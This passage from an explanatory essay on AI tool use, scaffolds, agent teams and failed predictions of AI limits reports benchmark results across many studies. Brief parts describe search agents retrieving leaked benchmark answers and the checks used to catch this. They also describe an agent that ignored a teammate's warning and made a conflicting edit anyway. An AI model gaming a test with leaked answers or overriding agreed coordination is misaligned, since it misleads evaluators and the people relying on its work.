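This comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the extra training. But in Yue and colleagues' text-only experiments, reinforcement learning tended to lower the score when the model had many attempts, so training alone probably doesn't explain the gap at 256 attempts.

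Python helped with more than arithmetic. One problem concerns polygons with $m$ sides of one length and $n$ of another, drawn inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. It asks how many pairs $(m, n)$ are possible, with both numbers at most 100. The model first reasoned its way to the equation

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

and then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs for a solution. The program counted 940, which is correct. A mathematician could get there without a computer by showing that a solution exists exactly when one of the two numbers is below 6 and the other is above it, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The model's program let it skip that insight, though a numerical search is not a proof.

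Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem could be solved by standard computation. Even on the problems least suited to it, access to Python raised the score at 256 attempts by about nine percentage points. The tested model sometimes used short programs to test a guess before trying to prove it.

The benefits are uneven. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also found higher scores with repeated attempts, but almost no improvement in geometry. Code that ran but contained a logical mistake could make results worse, while code that failed to run sometimes helped, because the error led the model to revise its reasoning. More calls aren't necessarily better. When Lin and Xu trained their model to use Python earlier, average calls per AIME problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy didn't change significantly.

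### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, each question has a clear answer that a quick internet search won't find. The table combines figures from R&D World (2026) with DeepSeek's own, as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. The last column divides the gain from tools by the share of questions the model got wrong without them.

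| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

All five models in the table could reach most of their with-tools score without tools. Models that scored lower without tools tended to gain more from them, as one would expect if looking things up partly makes up for missing knowledge. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools, but the two were level with tools. The developers used different setups, so small score differences between companies' models mean little.

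"With tools" can also mean several changes at once. A summary of Mythos Preview's test on *Humanity's Last Exam* lists web search, page retrieval, code execution and context compression, which let the model use up to 3 million tokens on a question. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from running code or from working longer on a question.

A model with web access might also find the answers online, since the exam is public. In the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model then checked the records of every attempt for answers taken from such sources. Confirmed cases counted as wrong answers.

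In 2025, researchers at Scale AI found that search agents had retrieved copies of the test data with the answers for about 3% of questions across three benchmarks, including this one. Blocking the site that hosted the copies lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which is less than half a percentage point over a whole test. Newer models search better and may find more copies, but copying on that scale would explain only a small part of the gains in the table.

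These checks don't rule out the model finding an answer in a legitimate source, such as a specialist paper. That can take skill, because the model has to work out what to look for and recognise the answer. But deriving the answer is a different skill, and the total scores don't separate the two.

### Does the credit belong to the model or the tool?

Mythos Preview scored about eight points lower without its tools, but the tools would have scored zero without a model to write the searches or the code. Because the two contributions depend on each other, the score has no natural division between them.

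A model with tools is arguably a modular system. A calculator is an engineered module, and it is perfectly encapsulated in Fodor's sense because it uses only its input. The arrangement resembles Fodor's picture of the mind, in which modules surround a general reasoner. Houliston and colleagues recommend a shift from "ever-larger monolithic models" to modular systems that learn to make queries. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduces this separation during pretraining, by training a model to look up facts in a database instead of memorising them.

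The main difference from the older systems is that a language model learns when to call a tool, what input to give it and how to use the result. In a rule-based translator, engineers fixed the order of the modules and the form of the data that passed between them.

Learning to use tools matters a great deal. When OpenAI introduced BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, in 2025, web access alone raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.6% to 1.9%. Deep Research, a system trained to browse, scored 51.5%. It also used a stronger model, so training in tool use doesn't explain the whole difference.

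*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) provides a closer comparison, because the models had the same tools before and after reinforcement learning. On tasks that combine several steps, the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, unlike in most text-only studies. Most of the improvement came from how the model used the information it retrieved, rather than what it searched for. Fine-tuning on the same data made the model solve fewer of these problems. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as attempts increased, across several training algorithms and types of model.

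How modular the system is also depends on the tool. If a general model gets a chess move from Stockfish and repeats it, Stockfish supplies all the chess skill, and a much weaker language model would do just as well. In the polygon problem, Python supplied no knowledge of polygons, so the model had to derive the equation and write the program itself. It built its own special-purpose part for that one problem, and a weaker model with Python might have failed.

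## The same model in different scaffolds

A scaffold passes tool calls back and forth, and it also controls what the model reads, how long it can work and what happens to the result. Developers write most scaffolds by hand, so any ability a scaffold adds comes from engineering rather than broad training.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a library's software charges late fees for books returned on the day they are due, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold copies the code to an isolated computer and calls the model.

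In the *action loop*, the cycle of requests and results, the scaffold also decides how much of each result the model sees. The model first searches the code for "fee", and the search finds 400 matches. Showing all 400 would fill the context with irrelevant lines, so the scaffold returns the first 50 and adds a note about the rest. The model narrows its search and finds the line `if returned >= due`, which should use `>` instead of `>=`.

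How easily the model can change that line depends on the *tool interface*. With only a command line, the model has to write a command that replaces the text, and a careless command could change other lines too. A dedicated editing tool might take the old text and the new text, and return an error unless the old text occurs exactly once.

Long tasks also need *context management*. After 60 steps, old search results might take up most of the context, so the scaffold has the model write a summary and then deletes the originals. If the summary leaves out the model's plan to check books due on days when the library is closed, the model may never check them.

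*Checking and retrying* can catch that mistake. The scaffold runs the project's tests, the test for a book due on a Sunday fails, and the model reads the error message and corrects the code. Other scaffolds have the model write several fixes and keep the one that passes the most tests, which is much like the hand-made selection rules used with o1-ioi.

A scaffold can also use *several agents*, for example one to write the fix and another to write new tests. Each needs its own copy of the code, and the scaffold needs a way to merge their changes.

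*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how differently real scaffolds divide this work between model and software. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has only about 100 lines of code and leaves nearly every choice to the model. Another, Agentless, has no open-ended loop and always finds the faulty code, writes a repair and tests it, in that order.

A scaffold can do so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The test also gave invented records the same score as correct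 ones. The researchers then left these decisions to the models and compared the records with the true ones. Scores now ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

### Published scores for the same model

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from Python projects, with hidden tests that determine whether a fix works. In results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of them with different scaffolds. Part of this range may come from differences between versions of the model, because the lowest score is labeled June 2024 and at least some of the others used an October version. Without the lowest score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%.

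The range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 also mixes two models, since 73.2% is Opus 4's score. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the tiny mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much more elaborate scaffold with file editing and web browsing. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own scaffold.

The differences are larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do various jobs on a command line. For the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and 76.4% in one called Meta-Harness.

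A higher score can also take more computation. In Meta-Harness, Opus 4.6 typically read 755,000 tokens per attempt and ran out of time in 7.9% of attempts. In Terminus 2, a simpler scaffold, it read 79,000 tokens, ran out of time in 18.2% of attempts and scored 62.9%. Changing the model made at least as much difference as changing the scaffold. In Terminus 2, GPT-5 scored 35.2% and the later GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%.

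These comparisons use scores that different teams submitted, with different prompts, settings and budgets. A team may also have adjusted its scaffold to suit the test.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) avoided most of these problems by running five models in three scaffolds on the same 139 questions, with three attempts at each. GAIA questions require work such as searching the web and reading files. Starace recorded his predictions before collecting any data.

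In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it takes the roles of a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, it writes a complete plan before it can use any tools, then carries it out. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off throughout.

The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. Those figures leave out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's web tool. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points instead of 28. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was 6 points.

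Some of the gap probably comes from the tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had the same search tool and text editor. Those two scaffolds also had nearly the same estimated effect on Opus, so their better tools could explain much of Opus's improvement over its results with ReAct.

How the scaffold organized the work still mattered for some models. With the same tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.0% of the harder questions when it planned first and 75.2% when it used three roles. On the easier questions, the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when it planned first. It scored 22.6%, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

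Models that made more tool calls did not get better results. On the harder questions, models made an average of 22 tool calls with ReAct and about six when they planned first. After a tool error, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 51% when they planned first and 57% with a three-role scaffold.

### Small differences in score, large differences in cost

Other controlled studies found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a popular set of software tasks, then ran three open models in three scaffolds on all 642. One scaffold was mini-SWE-agent. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

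| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was unexplained. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

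Most of these scores were above 95%, so a better scaffold had little room to help. But *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on much harder work. It gave agents 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100 in three scaffolds, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. GPT-5.2's average time per task varied more, from 16 minutes in the fastest scaffold to 30 minutes in the slowest.

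The scaffolds in these two studies were all capable, general-purpose agents that could run commands and work with files. Once a model can do that and read the results, extra features may add little. A scaffold that lacks something the task needs can lower a model's score far more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite results on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist scaffold.

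### When the scaffold changes the ranking

A scaffold that helped every model equally would not change their ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) examined how often scaffolds help models equally. Its main data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. It estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high value means that a new set of similar tests would give much the same ranking.

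For rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. More tasks would not fix this, because even with an unlimited number, the reliability of a model ranking is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and $n$ is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.67 and ten give 0.91. On the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

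Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the rankings of the same models would be under two different scaffolds. Agreement between rankings was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, but only 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The plausible range for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

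*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* goes further and argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model when leading models of similar ability do long tasks. It says an experiment that varies both and finds that the model matters more would refute this. Dan and colleagues' experiment comes close to doing so, since the model explained nine times as much variance as the scaffold. But most of the variance explained by the model came from Inkling, the weakest one. The average scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by 0.9 points, and for those two models the scaffolds' averages differ by almost as much. So among models of similar ability, neither the choice of model nor the choice of scaffold mattered much on those tasks.

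### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

The narrow range for Opus on SWE-bench Verified seems to support this idea. A better comparison uses the same two scaffolds for successive Claude models. These figures come from Guo and colleagues, except for the last column, which is the gain divided by the share of problems the model failed in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with extra tools | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of earlier failures |
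|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |

The gain in points roughly halved, mostly because the later models had fewer failures left to correct. As a share of each model's failures, the gain fell only a little. The settings behind these scores may not match exactly.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Excluding attempts spoiled by the tool fault, the gaps on the easier GAIA questions fit this prediction, at 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus, the strongest Claude model, therefore depended little on the scaffold (or its tools) for easy questions, but as much as the other models did for hard ones.

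A strong model can make ordinary software repairs with a very simple scaffold, because it can choose its own steps and write its own tests. It still needs access to the code and some record of earlier work. As models improve, people also give them larger projects, which can require kinds of support that small repairs don't.

### Thousands of agents, dozens of agents

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of such a project. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version in Lean. It took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents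 used a general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team switched to a scaffold based on Prove2Me, a platform for shared mathematical work. It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can find and reuse one another's results.

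In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, and caught several false ones this way. On the third day, one agent noticed that another's plan relied on a false claim about certain power series. The other agent worked through an example, agreed and dropped the plan. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

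OpenAI used far more agents for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On September 8, 2026, it published a computer-checked proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' method came partly from people outside the company.

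Neither project had a single-agent run for comparison, so nobody knows whether one agent could have done the same work. It would have taken much longer, since one agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to write six billion tokens. The failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem are the closest thing to a control, and they suggest that the shared graph mattered. But they also came earlier, and some of their work went into the final proof.

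### Two agents worse than one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of two agents with a single agent. Its 652 software tasks each require two new features in the same program. In the team version, each agent received only one of the features and worked on its own copy of the code. The two could exchange messages at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent built both features.

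Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a case where one agent warned that the other's planned edit would conflict with its own work, and the other acknowledged the warning but made the edit anyway.

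Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better. The researchers also left out the shared plans and assigned roles that many team scaffolds provide, to test how well the models coordinate by themselves.

Adding a reviewer can also make results worse. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* reports a test with 116 coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% alone. When a GPT-5.5 agent could rewrite its solutions, the rate fell to 82.8%, because the reviewer fixed three failures but broke 13 correct solutions. The cost more than doubled. Another group at Stanford gave a single agent and a team the same amount of computation, and the single agent generally did at least as well. The researchers' explanation, reported in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, is that some information can get lost each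 time one agent passes work to another.

Mathematics in Lean avoids much of this problem. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, any agent can use it knowing only its statement, which resembles the encapsulation of a classical module. In CooperBench, by contrast, the two features overlapped in the code, so each agent needed to know what the other was doing. Teams therefore seem most useful when a project divides into many pieces that software can check separately.

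### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that general intelligence could come from many specialised AI services working together, without any single model that could do everything. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he updates the idea for language models. He expects large general models to specialise in understanding requests and coordinating work, while smaller models and other software do most of the detailed tasks.

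Part of Drexler's case is about cost. Larger models also need more training data, so the cost of training grows roughly with the square of a model's size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large model, and each would be cheaper to run. Drexler accepts that specialists need expert knowledge, suitable data and good coordination, but he thinks AI can increasingly help with all three.

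Several findings support Drexler. Relatively small translation models performed nearly as well as much larger general ones, and chess engines and AlphaFold remain useful as tools. A script with no language model nearly matched the leading models when its scaffold handled the difficult steps. Drexler's own example is Biomni, where a language model coordinates 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases to do things the model can't do alone.

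The agent teams support only part of his view. They show that coordination can extend what a model achieves, but the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were copies of one general model, so they divided up the work without having different abilities. DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction with DeepSeek-V4, training specialists and then combining them into one network.

His cost argument also leaves out the skills that specialists share. If a chemistry model and a law model both need to learn English and basic reasoning, training them separately means paying for that training twice. Many of the best specialist models for translation and programming began as general models for this reason. Drexler admits that in 2019 he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs". His account of AI services can explain how a system gains abilities that its main model lacks, but not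 why that model already has so many. To test whether specialisation adds anything beyond coordination, researchers could give a team of specialists and a team of identical general models the same project, scaffold and budget.

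## The record of tasks said to need a different kind of intelligence

In the 1980s, AI researchers began to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that only a program with the full range of human intelligence could solve them. The usual examples were understanding language, interpreting images and handling surprises while solving any real-world problem. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" in complexity theory. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing that every problem in a large class translates into it, so a fast method for that one would solve them all. Nobody has such a proof for AI-complete problems, so the label is an expert guess.

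The claim that a task is AI-complete, meaning that it requires general intelligence, is wrong if a program that can do only that task masters it. If a general model masters the task, the claim may still be right, because the task may have needed all of that generality. Some predictions about AI also make a different claim, that a task needs mechanisms current systems lack.

### The box in the pen

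The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to work full time on machine translation and became one of its best-known critics. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagines a story in which a boy finds his toy box after looking for it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that the pen in this story is a playpen.

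Bar-Hillel's reason was that readers use their knowledge of the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, and no dictionary or program gave a computer that knowledge. In 1949 Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers.

When he put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Anyone who knows a room has exactly eight chairs also knows it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

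Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, disagreed. Masterman (1959) took three of Bar-Hillel's sentences and set out to handle the features they shared. She made the more modest claim that fully automatic translation could be "reasonably idiomatic".

Bar-Hillel said that high-quality automatic translation would not come in the foreseeable future, and for about 50 years he was right. Then neural networks, and later general models, produced translations that professional judges sometimes preferred to human ones. He was arguably right that translation needs general knowledge, but he wrongly thought that machines could not have it. He imagined people supplying the machine with an encyclopedia, whereas a network acquires much of that knowledge by learning to predict varied text.

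His own sentence is now a poor test because it appears in so many papers that a model could have memorised the answer. Even the best systems still make major errors in difficult texts, so his claim about *high quality* has not failed completely. In 1971 he accepted that quality depends on who is reading and why, so rougher automatic translations could sometimes be good enough.

### Chess without general intelligence

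In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs might one day do so, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The book points to research finding that chess masters perceive meaningful groups of pieces, and do not simply look further ahead than weaker players.

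In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalls that the prediction seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *An Architect of A.I* (The Dish, 2013) describes how Deep Blue considered each legal move, the possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps, then scored the resulting positions. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, compared with a few dozen for Kasparov. Deep Blue had no general intelligence, so chess was not AI-complete.

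After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He didn't change his view of intelligence. He said a program could bypass deep thinking, much as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he objects that we learn nothing about how people play chess from Deep Blue's success. General models can now talk about poetry, but they are still much weaker at chess than dedicated engines.

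### Sentences that differ by one word

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", it means the suitcase. They claimed that anything that could tell what the pronoun meant in a series of these sentences was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people".

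The two versions share almost all their words, so statistics about which words tend to occur together should help a program little. It would need some information about trophies and suitcases. The reasoning is much the same as in Bar-Hillel's example, but software can score this test.

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later, a version of RoBERTa, a network pretrained on general text, scored 90.1%, about as well as people. Its developers had fine-tuned it on a large collection of similar problems. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which two of the test's three inventors co-wrote, confirms that several systems of this type had passed 90% by 2019.

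Few people concluded that RoBERTa was thinking in the full-bodied sense. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. Scores fell substantially, and models without the fine-tuning did no better than guessing. Some of the earlier success had therefore come from accidental clues in the questions. These results are evidence against the test and the models of 2019, but they are weak evidence about whether much larger models have the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

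### Three versions of ARC

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that a high score on a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. To measure this, he made a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and then apply it to a new grid.

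Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning (the training of large neural networks), seemed able to approach ARC. Every puzzle in the test follows a new rule and comes with only a few examples, whereas deep learning usually needs many examples of the same kind. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private test tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task.

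For five years the claim held up well. In 2024 GPT-4o scored only about 5% on ARC, despite far more pretraining than any model had in 2019. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public ARC puzzles, which helped, but the larger change was reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length before answering. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance. He has remained sceptical of pretraining by itself, and argued in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that it "has plateaued on true generalization".

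Leading models could solve most of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, about a year after its release. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a sequence of actions (Chollet, 2026). The games use no language and require no outside knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects. People solved all of them, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

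By July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. GPT-6 reached 99.95% on September 2. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these November scores for the leading companies' models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

These scores depend heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The standard one is close to no scaffold at all, since the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

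| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, so the model still has to work out the rules itself. Some scaffolds, by contrast, are written for one particular game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

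At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels compared, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had measured how many actions about 500 members of the public took. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it won.

Chollet's claim about the techniques of 2019 was reasonable, and pretraining alone did not solve his puzzles. But the systems that solved them are still deep neural networks, with post-training and a general-purpose scaffold added. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not consider Astra artificial general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh makes a similar objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is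 here. Experts disagree*, saying that the test measures only a specific part of general intelligence.

### Original mathematics

Yann LeCun has long argued that predicting text does not give a system a proper model of the world or the ability to plan. In a podcast interview in March 2025, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that language models had enormous memories and good retrieval but could not invent solutions to new problems. His claim covered every field, but mathematics is the clearest test because experts know which problems are open and can check a proof.

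Within 14 months, an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November 2026. These were new solutions by any ordinary standard. But the models had received extensive post-training, so their success does not show that text prediction alone would have been enough.

A weaker version of the claim still stands. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in 2025 that language models are like excellent students, who answer other people's questions but do not ask the unexpected ones that lead to great discoveries. People chose the problems in those two cases. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, describes a similar division of work in physics. Nathaniel Craig picked a problem outside his usual field and proposed a strategy, which he revised over several rounds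 with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. Astra then led the proof, in a 123-page manuscript.

### Why five failures prove less than they seem to

| Claim | What did the task | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Translation needs knowledge that machines can't have (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Translation networks, then general models | Mostly broad training, with post-training for accuracy |
| Only a generally intelligent program will beat everyone at chess (Hofstadter, 1979) | Deep Blue, 1997 | A special-purpose system |
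| Passing a test of Winograd schemas takes real thinking (Levesque and colleagues, 2012) | RoBERTa, 2019 | Broad training, then fine-tuning on similar problems |
| Existing machine learning can't approach ARC (Chollet, 2019) | o3 in 2024, GPT-6 Astra in 2026 | Post-training of general models, plus a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 |
| Language models can't solve new problems (LeCun, 2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic models, 2026 | Broad training and post-training, in unknown proportions |

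It is tempting to conclude that the next such claim will fail too. By Laplace's rule of succession, if $s$ out of $n$ past claims failed, the chance that the next one fails is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

which comes to 6/7, or about 86%, for five failures out of five. But the rule assumes that the five are a fair sample, and people remember them largely *because* they failed. If experts had made 40 such claims and 20 had failed, a list of the five most famous failures would still be five out of five.

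The record is also lopsided because a claim that no machine will ever do a task can be proven wrong but never confirmed. The record can therefore contain only failed predictions and open cases, however good the experts are.

Some predictions about the limits of AI have been accurate. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

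The list of tasks said to need a different kind of intelligence has been shrinking, but it may never be empty. Developers make the fastest progress on tasks with plenty of training data and results that are easy to check. The remaining tasks therefore differ from those already solved, and progress on translation is weak evidence of how hard it will be to teach a robot to load a washing machine.

### Hands and bodies

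Physical manipulation looks at first like the strongest candidate for a task on which general models stay stuck while they improve at other things.

On November 25, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis released a benchmark in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models got no laundry into the washing machine and put only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. Grasping was the main problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had moved it by squeezing it between its palms, without closing its fingers.

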